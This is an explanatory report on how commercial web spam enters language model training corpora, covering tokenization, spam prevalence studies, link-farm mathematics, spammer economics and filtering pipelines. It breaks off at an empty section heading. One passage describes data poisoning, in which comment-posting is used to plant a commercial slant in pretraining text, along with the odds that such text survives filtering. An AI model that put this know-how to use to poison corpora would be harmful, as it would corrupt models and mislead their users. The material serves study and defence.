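# Commercial web spam in language model training data and its effects on the models

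## What web spam is and how a web page becomes training text

Web spam is text, links or whole pages that people publish mainly to raise a site's search ranking or draw commercial traffic, and that have little value for readers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained mostly on text that automated programs copy from the open web, including spam. Developers filter out much of the spam, but the rest could affect what a model learns, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how easily outsiders can tamper with it.

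A Chinese news page with a timestamp of 18 October 2019 shows how web spam can become training text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the page in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Most of it is ordinary text, but the top and bottom are full of gambling phrases. One of them, 大发快三 (pronounced "da fa kuai san", the name of a lottery game), occurs 67 times. This pattern is consistent with a hacked site, but also with an owner renting out the space. The page's address no longer works, but a copy survives in mC4, a multilingual collection that Google researchers made by cleaning a public archive of the web. A later paper from the same group, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), reports that mC4 was the training text for mT5, a Google language model covering 101 languages, so the lottery's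 name was in the pool of text from which mT5 learned Chinese.

### The kinds of web spam

Google's search policies define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring a page prominently. The current wording also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results. Researchers have often used broader categories, which *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* lists as content spam, link spam and page hiding.

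Keyword stuffing is the crudest kind of content spam. The spammer repeats search terms, or lists of cities and phone numbers, until the text no longer makes sense. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025), a study of Indonesian websites defaced by gambling promoters, found the word "slot" 715 times on a single page of an academic site. Other spammers copy text from another site, sometimes swapping in synonyms to disguise the copying. Some use software to generate thousands of pages that attract search traffic, instead of copying them. Google's rule against such pages applies however the publisher makes them. Doorway pages are near-duplicates that each target one query or town and send every visitor to the same destination.

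Link spam exploits the fact that search engines treat a page as important if many other pages link to it. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Marc Spaniol describes a link farm as one target page and a set of boosting pages under the spammer's control. The farm also needs links from honest sites, and comment spam is a cheap way to get them. Software posts bland remarks on other people's blogs and forums, signed with a link and a string of search terms. In Google's example, "Paul" gives thanks for the great info and signs with a phrase about the best pizza in San Diego. Paid articles can also carry links, and they may be perfectly grammatical, like Google's example, which begins by saying that there are many wedding rings on the market.

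Other techniques hide the spam or exploit another site's reputation. Cloaking means showing search engines one page, such as a travel guide, and human visitors another, such as one about discount drugs. A crawler that gathers training text could receive either version. Hackers add text, links or entire pages to other people's sites, often in white letters on a white background so that the owner does not notice. Spammers also buy expired domains whose old reputation still helps them rank in search results, for example to put casino text on a former primary school's website. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced explicit policies against this practice and against mass-produced content, both of which the company had seen growing.

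### Where promotion ends and spam begins

Search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making pages rank higher, includes many unobjectionable practices, such as writing clear titles and making pages load properly. Advertising is legitimate too. Google accepts bought links as long as the publisher marks them in the page's code as sponsored or as links to disregard for ranking. It also accepts paid articles that exist to reach a publication's own readers, but its policy bars those that the publisher hosts mainly because the site's standing will lift them in search results. Going by Google's examples, a coupon section that a newspaper's editors have visibly curated is probably acceptable, while an unsigned article probably breaks the policy if it links to a marketplace for cannabidiol oils, copies the seller's text and appears in none of the site's menus. Google does not apply manual penalties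 under this policy to results in the European Economic Area.

Whether a page is spam therefore depends on its purpose, which is hard to judge from the page itself. It is even harder to judge when a model trains on plain text, because the text leaves out the page's code, including any tag that marks a link as "sponsored". The remaining words can be identical in an honest advertisement and a dishonest one.

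Some practitioners describe their methods as ethical optimisation, while a strict definition of spam counts any attempt to raise a page's rank without improving the page. People who label spam by hand also run into this disagreement. Castillo, Donato and colleagues recruited a large and varied group of judges to label websites for *A reference collection for web spam* (2006), which describes the first public web spam collection to include both page contents and links. The judges had a "borderline" label as well as "normal" and "spam", according to the blog post *SIGGIR Web Spam Research 2006* (2007).

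Chinese phrases are also hard to label because a phrase can be suspect when its parts are not. 菲律宾 means "Philippines" and 申博 can mean "apply for a PhD", but together they name an offshore gambling brand. In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues told their twelve labellers to search for doubtful phrases on Google and to mark one as adult or gambling content if at least three of the first five results were of that type. They also told the labellers that no label is absolutely correct and that they should trust their own understanding of the language. The categories cover much more than spam. The classifier trained on these labels flagged the names of iQiyi, a mainstream video service, and Honor of Kings, a very popular game. A count of "polluted" text by this method is therefore only a rough measure of spam.

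### From web server to corpus

The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. The main public source of these copies is Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 whose archive now exceeds ten pebibytes, or roughly eleven million gigabytes. Its August 2026 crawl took two weeks and captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, totaling 360 tebibytes before compression, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). Open pretraining corpora, the text collections on which models first learn, rely heavily on Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it accounts for 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, and 100% of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

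English is the most common language in Common Crawl. In their 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues estimated that it is the primary language of 45.14% of the text records, compared with 5.19% for Chinese. Each monthly crawl therefore contains about nine terabytes of plain text in English and one terabyte in Chinese. These figures are approximate because software assigns the language labels. Since 2018, Common Crawl has used a detector that can assign up to three languages to a page, and the audit counted only the first.

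Common Crawl deliberately does little to keep spam out. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the organisation holds that less curation leaves more room for researchers, and its crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, a signal that link farms exist to fake. In 2025 Common Crawl published a post, *From SEO to AIO*, urging businesses to get their content into AI training data, and in 2026 it released a free guide for SEO professionals on staying visible to the crawl. Such material gives people with something to sell a reason to care about what the crawler picks up, though it isn't itself spam.

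Developers then turn the crawl into a corpus, in steps whose order varies slightly between projects. Text extraction removes the page's code, menus and other page elements and keeps the prose. It also removes most ordinary banner ads. Graf and colleagues found that the content of automatically placed ads does not appear in the scraped text, whereas comments usually do. Language identification labels each document so that developers can keep the languages they want. Simple rules discard pages from blocklisted addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Deduplication removes copies. A quality classifier, usually a small, fast model, scores the remaining documents, and developers drop those below a chosen threshold. The news page with the lottery phrases got through mC4's version of this process, perhaps because most of it was ordinary text.

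### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the corpus into tokens, units that range from a single byte to a whole phrase. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. Most developers build that list with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes, counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

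Suppose a tiny corpus contains the lottery name "dafakuaisan" 60 times, "dafa" alone another 25 times, "kuaisan" alone 10 times, and the greeting "nihao" (hello) 40 times. Each syllable stands for one Chinese character and is a starting unit. The merges run as follows.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | da + fa | 85 | dafa |
| 2 | kuai + san | 70 | kuaisan |
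| 3 | dafa + kuaisan | 60 | dafakuaisan |
| 4 | ni + hao | 40 | nihao |

After three merges, the lottery's name becomes a single token, before "hello" does. A real run takes extra merges to build each character from its three bytes, but otherwise works the same way. 大发快三 is a single token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Tokenizers commonly split text at spaces before they merge anything, so an English phrase such as "best online casino" stays in three pieces however often spammers repeat it. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a whole slogan can become a single token. A vocabulary is therefore a rough record of which strings were frequent in the text used to build it, and a much better record for Chinese spam than for English. The developer may later train the model on different text, in which some of these tokens hardly occur, and models tend to handle such tokens badly.

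### Pretraining, log loss and post-training

Pretraining is one exercise repeated over an enormous number of tokens, often trillions. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token:

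loss = −log *p*(actual next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

This formula rewards the model for matching the frequencies in the corpus, whether or not the text is true or useful. A token from a casino advertisement counts as much as a token from a chemistry textbook. Suppose that 60% of the occurrences of a phrase like "the best online casino is" continue with one brand's name. If the model gives that brand probability *p*, its average loss on the choice between this brand and anything else is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.6. A spammer who changes that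 proportion in the corpus therefore changes the probability that training pushes the model toward.

Repeating a name on one page probably influences a model less than the raw count suggests. After the model has processed the lottery's name 66 times in a row, it can predict the 67th mention with near certainty, so the loss is tiny and the parameters barely change. The same 67 mentions on 67 different pages would change them much more.

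After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They first train it on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of requests with good answers, a step called instruction tuning, and then usually reward it for responses that people or automated graders prefer. Most web spam enters during pretraining, where there is too much text for anyone to read. Post-training can hide some of the spam's effects. When Graf and colleagues planted a commercial slant in pretraining text and followed it with clean instruction tuning, the slant weakened but did not disappear.

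### How spam could matter

Spam may simply waste resources. Training on each token takes computing time, and a model has a limited number of parameters in which to store what it learns. Any computing time and parameters used to predict the wording of gambling sites are not available for anything else, and a slogan that occupies a vocabulary slot displaces a more useful string. The amount of waste depends on how much spam is in the corpus and how many resources the model needs to learn to distinguish it from other text.

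Spam also contains claims, many of them false or slanted because its authors are selling something. One of Google's examples of spam is a sponsored review of payday loans that its author distributes to sites across the web. Unless deduplication removes the copies, each one counts as separate evidence under log loss. The damage ought to be worst on subjects where promoters write far more than anyone else, and slight where there is plenty of honest text.

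In data poisoning, someone deliberately plants text to change how a model behaves. Software that posts spam links in comment sections can just as easily post a false claim about a company. The attacker cannot choose which pages the crawler visits or which filters a developer runs, so Graf and colleagues treat success as a probability. Their "probability of inclusion" is the chance that a page accepts outside text, times the chance that crawling and extraction preserve it, times the chance that the filters let it through. In their simulations, planted comments did not fare significantly differently from natural ones in extraction and quality filtering, so a pipeline that lets ordinary comments into a corpus can also let in an attacker's.

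## Field studies of how common web spam is and what it earns

### Hand counts from 2004 and 2009

The early counts of web spam come from people who worked on search engines. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million that the crawler of Microsoft's MSN Search collected in August 2004. They inspected each page in the sample and labelled 2,364 of them, or 13.8%, as spam. They defined a spam page as one that exists solely to raise its own ranking or that of an affiliated page, without becoming more useful to the viewer.

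The share of pages that were spam varied by domain and language. In separate samples, about 70% of pages on .biz addresses were spam, compared with about 35% on .us and none on .edu. About a quarter of French pages were spam, the highest share among the five languages tested. Some spammers joined words together, as in "freepictures" and "freemp3", to catch people who forgot the space when typing a search, and every sampled page whose words averaged ten letters was spam.

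The 13.8% figure probably understates spam on the open web in 2004, because the crawler favoured well-connected pages and filtered out some spam. Other studies of the period put the share between 6% and 22%.

Much higher figures come from ClueWeb09, a research collection of one billion pages crawled in early 2009. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010) reports what its authors' two teams found while preparing for TREC, an annual competition for search systems. One team's test searches returned almost nothing but spam. It judged 756 pages drawn from the top ten results of 67 searches and marked 612 (81%) as spam. The other team, using different searches and a different system, marked 295 of 461 (64%). In a smaller subset of 50 million pages, the second team's share fell to 46%.

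These are shares of search results, and spammers write pages specifically to appear there. Cormack and colleagues also used a broad definition of spam, which included any "junk" page that was unlikely to be relevant to a search that might retrieve it, regardless of its author's intent.

They then built a filter on the assumption that spammers would target popular searches. They took the 1,000 most popular queries of 2008, beginning with "britney spears", retrieved ten pages for each and labelled all of them as spam without looking. For examples of legitimate pages, they used sites listed in a human-edited directory. The resulting filter gave a spam page a higher spam score than a legitimate one about 88% of the time, and combining it with two other filters worked better still. Across the competition entries, average results were best when the researchers removed the 70% of the collection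 with the highest spam scores from the combined filter. One simple system went from fewer than one relevant page in its top ten to more than four. That doesn't mean 70% of the web was spam in 2009, since there were only 50 search topics and a filter can discard many harmless pages without hurting the results for those 50.

### Product reviews and affiliate links

Product reviews are an obvious place to look for spam because they can earn money through affiliate links, which pay the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", roughly every two weeks for most of a year, ending in September 2023. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results.

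Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages in product-review results from Startpage, which shows Google's results, and 42% of those from Bing, but on only 2.35% of a general collection of 79 million popular English pages. They were therefore about twelve times as common in Google's product-review results as in the collection, and people who judge the web by their searches will overestimate the share of pages in a crawl that contain them.

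Affiliate links do not make a page spam, because some sites that test products carefully also use them. Bevendorff and colleagues therefore sorted the most frequent sites by hand. They labelled a site "spam" only if it had seemingly generated product lists and no genuine editorial content. Four sites (9%) in Startpage's results met that description, as did 14 (23%) in Bing's and 19 (31%) in DuckDuckGo's. Another 15% or 16% were "review content farms", which mass-produce superficial buying guides and have a little editorial content. The two judges gave the same label about three-quarters of the time and chose the more favourable label when they disagreed.

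Pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links on average, and their wording was more repetitive. Google's ranking updates removed spam sites, sometimes within two weeks, but pages with affiliate links slowly recovered between updates. Some of the spam sites started as apparently legitimate review pages and later switched to publishing product listings copied from Amazon in bulk.

### Machine-written pages since ChatGPT

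Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have also been counting pages that language models wrote. These counts are relevant to spam because language models make text, one of its main ingredients, much cheaper to produce. But a machine-written page isn't necessarily spam. A plumber who asks a chatbot to describe the firm's services is doing nothing deceptive, and underpaid human writers also produce plenty of spam.

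Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these measurements in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and checked them with AI-text detection software. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points per year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points per year after that.

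Visokay and colleagues estimated false alarms by AI detectors using crawls from before 2022, when hardly any web pages can have been machine-written. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. They used test collections of known authorship to estimate how often AI text was missed, and their statistical model corrects for both errors. The corrections are weakest outside English, where the detector caught only 36% of the machine-written test texts and the tests left out many languages, including French, Spanish and Japanese.

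AI text, like spam in 2004, is most common on commercial addresses and least common on academic ones. Its estimated share was 29.5% on .com pages and about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. It was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages without any English. Sites with few links from important sites had the most AI text, and the two groups of sites with the fewest such links accounted for nearly four-fifths of the overall growth. These groups are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, so spam alone does not explain the growth there.

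Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same main detector but found a much lower figure, flagging 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026 as written or substantially edited by AI. Missed detections explain only a small part of the difference. The detector caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text in Visokay and colleagues' tests, and correcting for that rate (10% divided by 0.72) raises the figure to only about 14%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the detector's settings and the choice of pages. Bestvater and colleagues' version flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a much stricter threshold. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

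He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted whole sites instead of pages. They called a site machine-dominated if, judging by 15 of its pages, most of its informational prose appeared to come from a language model. In tests on sites from 2014, the method wrongly flagged about one in 800. Of 117,069 sites sampled from Common Crawl's archives for 2020 to 2026, 7.3% were machine-dominated. The share was 2.0% among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the second half of 2022, and 25.0% among those from the first half of 2025. It then dipped and was 20.9% for early 2026. The dip may not be a real decline, because the detector missed all text from newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

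This study also comes closest to connecting machine-written text with spam. About 80% of the machine-dominated sites from Common Crawl were clearly run to make money, for example through advertising, affiliate links or selling a service, compared with about 60% of other sites. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had together published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

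### Why the figures do not form a trend

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took monthly samples from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of new English articles have been mostly AI-generated since early 2025. It counted only articles and lists that had a publication date and a particular tag in the page's code.

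| Study | Pages from | What the researchers sampled | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ntoulas and colleagues | 2004 | English pages in a search engine's crawl | Pages built to manipulate ranking | 13.8% |
| Cormack and colleagues | 2009 | Top ten search results | Spam and other junk | 46–81% |
| Bevendorff and colleagues | 2022–23 | Frequent sites in Google's product-review results | Generated product lists without editorial content | 9% |
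| Dolezal and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Newly published websites | AI-generated or AI-assisted text | About 35% |
| Graphite | Early 2026 | New English articles | Mostly AI-generated text | About 50% |
| He and Govindan | Early 2026 | Sites first archived in that period | Sites dominated by AI text | 20.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | English pages of any age | AI-written or substantially edited text | 10% |
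| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | Pages of any age and language | AI-generated or AI-edited text | About 24% |

These numbers can't be read as a trend in spam because they were measured in different ways. The first three rows describe spam or junk, and the others describe authorship. Some researchers counted pages and others counted sites, so a farm with 20,000 articles weighs heavily in a count of pages but only counts once in a count of sites. Spam that ranks well also gets far more weight in a sample of search results than in a sample from a crawl.

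The share of AI text also depends heavily on the age of the pages. Suppose a crawl holds 1,000 pages, 300 of them from after ChatGPT's release, and AI wrote 100 of those 300. AI text then makes up a third of the recent pages but only 10% of the crawl. These made-up numbers roughly match the result of Bestvater and colleagues, who flagged over a third of the pages they could date to after the release. Dating pages is difficult, however. The Pew Research Center, where Bestvater and colleagues work, notes that only about 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a publication date in their code.

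Nobody seems to have repeated the 2004 hand count on a recent general crawl. Such a count would need a random sample and human judges applying a written definition of spam. Without it, a rise in commercial spam over the past twenty years is plausible but unmeasured. On quality, Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites resembled one another more closely than other sites did, but found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements.

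### What a link is worth

Besides writing pages, spammers need to arrange links to them, because search engines also look at links. The classic way to score pages by their links is PageRank, the method on which Google's founders built their search engine. It models a surfer who follows a random link with probability *c*, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. On a web of *N* pages, the average score is 1/*N*, and a page with no incoming links scores (1 − *c*)/*N*, or 0.15/*N*, from random jumps alone.

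Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Link Spam Alliances*, studied how a spammer should arrange links to exploit this system. Take a simple link farm in which *k* farm pages each link only to a target page, and the target links back to all of them. Let *t* be the target's score and *f* the score of each farm page. The surfer reaches a farm page by a random jump or from the target, which divides its influence equally among *k* links:

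*f* = (1 − *c*)/*N* + *ct*/*k*

The surfer reaches the target by a random jump or from any of the farm pages:

*t* = (1 − *c*)/*N* + *ckf*

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1 + *ck*) / ((1 + *c*)*N*)

With 100 farm pages, the target scores about 46.5/*N*, which is 46 times the average page's score and 310 times the score of a page that nobody links to. Much of this score depends on the target's links back to the farm. If the target linked elsewhere instead, and none of that traffic returned, its score would be only 12.9/*N*.

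Each additional farm page adds about 0.46/*N* to the target's score, so a spammer can keep raising it by adding pages. But a single link from an established site can raise the score more than the whole farm does. Suppose a page with a score of 1,000/*N* has 50 outgoing links and the spammer buys one of them. The link passes 0.85 × (1,000/*N*)/50, or 17/*N*, to the target. Some of that score then circulates between the target and its farm, which raises the total gain to about 61/*N*. The spammer would need about 133 more farm pages to get the same gain. Spammers therefore buy links, post them in the comments on reputable blogs and break into university websites to plant them.

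Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that connecting several link farms can improve the ranking of every participant, which gives competing spammers a reason to trade links. A study by He and Govindan found what looks like a modern link-selling operation. Thirty-two nearly identical machine-written sites carried no advertisements or affiliate links, but all linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose members pay for links that raise their search rankings. The articles on such sites, about jewellery or science for instance, have little purpose except to surround the links.

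### How search engines discount links

In PageRank, every page gets some score from random jumps, and link farms exploit this. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, works like PageRank but sends the random jumps only to a small set of reputable sites picked by experts. Trust spreads from these sites along links, on the assumption that good sites seldom link to spam.

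For an isolated farm without random jumps, the equations above become *f* = *ct*/*k* and *t* = *ckf*, which together give *t* = *c*²*t*. Since *c* is less than 1, *t* must be zero, however many pages the farm has. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, reports that fewer than 200 trusted sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant part of the web then indexed by AltaVista, an early search engine.

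TrustRank has two weaknesses. An honest site in a neglected language or subject may receive little trust because it is many links away from any trusted site. A link from a trusted site also counts in full even if a spammer bought or planted it, so the method shifts spammers' demand from farm pages to links on reputable sites.

In 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to give no credit to links marked with the nofollow tag, and blogging software began adding the tag automatically to links in comments. Since 2019 Google has treated it as a hint rather than a strict instruction. The tag reduces the reward for comment spam but doesn't prevent it, because posting to one more blog takes the spammer almost no effort, some blogs don't use the tag, and readers may click on the link anyway.

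Search engines also discount links without the help of site owners. Google's Penguin update of 2012 lowered the ranking of sites that benefited from link schemes. A competitor could therefore harm a site by buying bad links to it. The 2016 version mostly ignored suspicious links instead of demoting the site. Money spent on a link farm is then wasted if Google recognises its links, but the spammer may not know which links Google ignores and so has some reason to buy more.

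All of these measures affect ranking but don't remove the text. A comment that no longer improves its author's search ranking is still on the page when Common Crawl copies it.

### What spammers earn

Spammers do not publish their earnings, so researchers have had to infiltrate their operations or buy their goods. Some of the best data concerns email spam, which often advertised the same shops as web spam. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent emails advertising an online pharmacy. They changed the links in some of the messages to lead to a harmless imitation of the pharmacy, and counted the visitors who tried to buy something. Almost 350 million messages produced about 10,500 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth roughly $2,700. About one visitor in 375 tried to buy something, but sending the messages cost very little.

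For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods that spam advertised to see which banks took the payments. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods in the study. The sellers could replace a website within hours, but finding another bank was much harder.

In *Juice* (2013), Wang and colleagues infiltrated a botnet that used hacked websites to push its pages into results for popular searches and sent visitors on to scams such as fake antivirus software. The operators profited while fake antivirus programs paid generous commissions, but struggled to find an equally profitable replacement when that trade collapsed. In *Search + Seizure* (2014), the team followed search results for 16 luxury brands over eight months and identified 52 spam campaigns that sold counterfeits. They estimated a shop's sales by placing orders at different times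 and comparing the order numbers. If a shop numbers its orders consecutively, the gap shows how many orders it received in between. When brand owners had a shop's address seized, the operators could redirect visitors to a new address.

Software also makes the links cheap. In *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator* (2011), Shin, Gupta and Myers examined XRumer, a popular program that registers accounts on forums, gets past tests meant to keep out bots, answers confirmation emails and posts messages containing the customer's links.

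These studies are more than a decade old and mostly concern illegal or counterfeit goods. A site that earns commissions from a mainstream shop receives smaller payments but runs little risk that its bank will drop it. Fortune (2024) reports that some spammers target Google's results to earn such commissions, and puts the search optimisation industry at $76 billion for 2023. That total includes much legitimate work, so it can't serve as an estimate of what spam earns.

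### The break-even point of a spam page

A simple calculation shows how the price of text affects the business. A page that lives on affiliate commissions pays for itself when

visits × conversion rate × commission = cost of the page

so the number of visits it needs is the cost divided by the product of the conversion rate and the commission. Suppose that 1% of visitors buy something and each sale earns the site $4. A visit is then worth four cents on average. Graphite puts the price of having a person write an article at "hundreds of dollars". At $200, the page needs 5,000 visits. If a language model writes it for five cents, two visits are enough.

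Advertising usually earns less per visit but does not require anyone to buy anything. The table assumes it earns half a cent per visit. All the prices except the rough cost of human writing are illustrative.

| Source of income | Income per visit | Visits to recover $200 | Visits to recover 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate sales | 4 cents | 5,000 | 2 |
| Advertising | 0.5 cents | 40,000 | 10 |

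Cheap text makes it worthwhile to target searches that hardly anyone makes. A page that earns money from affiliate sales and gets one visit every ten days would take about 137 years to recover the $200 cost of a human-written article, but only about 20 days to recover the five-cent cost of a generated one. Cheap text also makes removal from search results less of a threat. Bevendorff and colleagues found that most review spam sites did not last long in Google's results, which would ruin someone who had paid for thousands of human-written articles but not someone who had generated them. The 290,000 posts in He and Govindan's group of 18 sites would have cost $58 million at $200 each, but $14,500 at five cents each.

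The calculation leaves out costs that AI does not reduce as much, such as buying a domain with a good reputation or paying for links. It also treats the number of visits as fixed. If every spammer can produce a page for five cents, more pages compete for the same searches and each gets fewer visits. Links and reputation then become the scarce resource, so spammers have more reason to take them from other people's sites.

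### Google's 2024 rules and their results

Google's March 2024 policies targeted several of these shortcuts. They included rules on mass-produced pages and expired domains, and a rule against third-party pages that borrow a host site's standing, which Google calls "site reputation abuse". This last rule took effect that May. In November 2024 Google tightened it by stating that a publisher's involvement in producing the pages does not excuse them.

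Google expected the March changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and in April 2024 it reported a reduction of 45%. It did not publish the sample of searches or the definition of low quality behind that figure, so outsiders cannot check it. Bevendorff and colleagues stopped collecting results six months before the rules appeared, so their study does not cover them. They found that Google's earlier updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect, so the 45% reduction may not have lasted.

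Later evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns other search engines. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google's results, and suggests that this is why their share of new articles stopped growing. Bing seems to have been more permissive. Of the 10,000 how-to searches that He and Govindan ran on Bing between February and August 2025, 44% returned at least one machine-dominated site in the top ten. The median rank of such sites was 12, only slightly worse than the median of 11 for other sites.

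Reuse of old domains was also common in the results from Bing, where Google's rule on expired domains does not apply. Of the machine-dominated sites, 1,669 had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of these had previously been nearly empty or had gone at least three years without an archived page, compared with about 6% of other sites. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

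In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's spam rule on site reputation was unfairly demoting news publishers that carry commercial partners' content. This content may be an important source of income for the publishers.

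## How filtering pipelines remove spam and what they miss

Search engines can rank a spam page lower, but a developer building a pretraining corpus has to either keep the page or delete it. Few steps in a filtering pipeline are designed to detect spam specifically. Most detect signs of poor text, such as repetition or missing punctuation, so they catch crude spam but miss well-written spam and delete a lot of legitimate text.

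### Choosing what to crawl

Filtering starts with the crawler's choice of pages. Common Crawl decides which hosts to visit mainly by a measure called harmonic centrality. A host is a site with its own web name, such as blog.example.com. The score of host *x* is

*H*(*x*) = sum over all other hosts *y* of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*)

where *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A host that links directly to *x* adds 1, a host two links away adds 1/2, and a host with no path to *x* adds nothing.

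A link farm raises this score slowly. A hundred farm hosts that nobody else links to add only 100 to their target's score. But suppose 10,000 hosts link to a popular blog, and a spammer posts a comment there linking to a site with no other incoming links. The site gains 1 for the blog and 1/2 for each of the 10,000 hosts, or 5,001. Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality doesn't divide a page's influence among its outgoing links, so the spammer's link counts in full even if the blog has thousands of others. Comment spam should therefore help a site get crawled, unless the crawler ignores links tagged nofollow. Nobody seems to have measured how much spam enters Common Crawl this way.

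Links are also a poor guide to useful text. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored three million Common Crawl pages with ten classifiers like those developers use to select training text, then simulated crawlers that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Crawlers that visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality, a link-based measure, collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawlers that visited hosts at random. A crawler given each host's share of high-scoring pages in advance would have collected four to eight times as many.

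About half of the variation in scores lay between hosts, so a few pages from a host give a fair idea of the rest. In Ostendorff's simulations, the best practical method was to fetch three pages from each host and then crawl the most promising hosts fully. With a small crawl budget, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. Such sampling would quickly expose a host full of gibberish, but a hacked university site would probably pass because most of its pages are genuine.

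*CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) describes a crawler that scores every page and follows links from the highest-scoring ones first. Yu and colleagues tested it on a stored copy of 900 million English pages. They estimated that a crawler that favours heavily linked pages would have to fetch almost five times as many pages to produce an equally good model. If crawlers adopted this method, spammers would gain less from links and more from text that the classifiers rate highly.

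### Blocklists and text extraction

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) document the next steps in detail in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They built FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first discard pages from sites on a blocklist of adult sites. A blocklist takes little computation to apply and is reliable for the sites on it, but it misses new domains. It also does little against casino text on a university's website, because blocking the address would remove the university's own pages too.

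C4, the English counterpart of mC4, also drops any page that contains a word from a list of "bad words". This removes a lot of pornographic spam, but it can also remove pages on sexual health, and it does not catch loan advertisements.

Text extraction removes some spam as a side effect. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but this version includes many menus and other standard page elements. Some extraction programs instead use the page's code to find the main content. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on text from two such programs with models trained on Common Crawl's version. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the models scored 24.1 and 24.5 with the extraction programs and 20.7 with Common Crawl's version.

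A good extractor should also remove the blocks of links that spammers put in footers and sidebars. It keeps paid articles and keyword-stuffed paragraphs because they are part of the main content. It may also keep white text on a white background, which can look like any other paragraph in the HTML. Extraction also damages some good pages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection wrote its own extractor because open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and computer code.

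### Rules on words, lines and repetition

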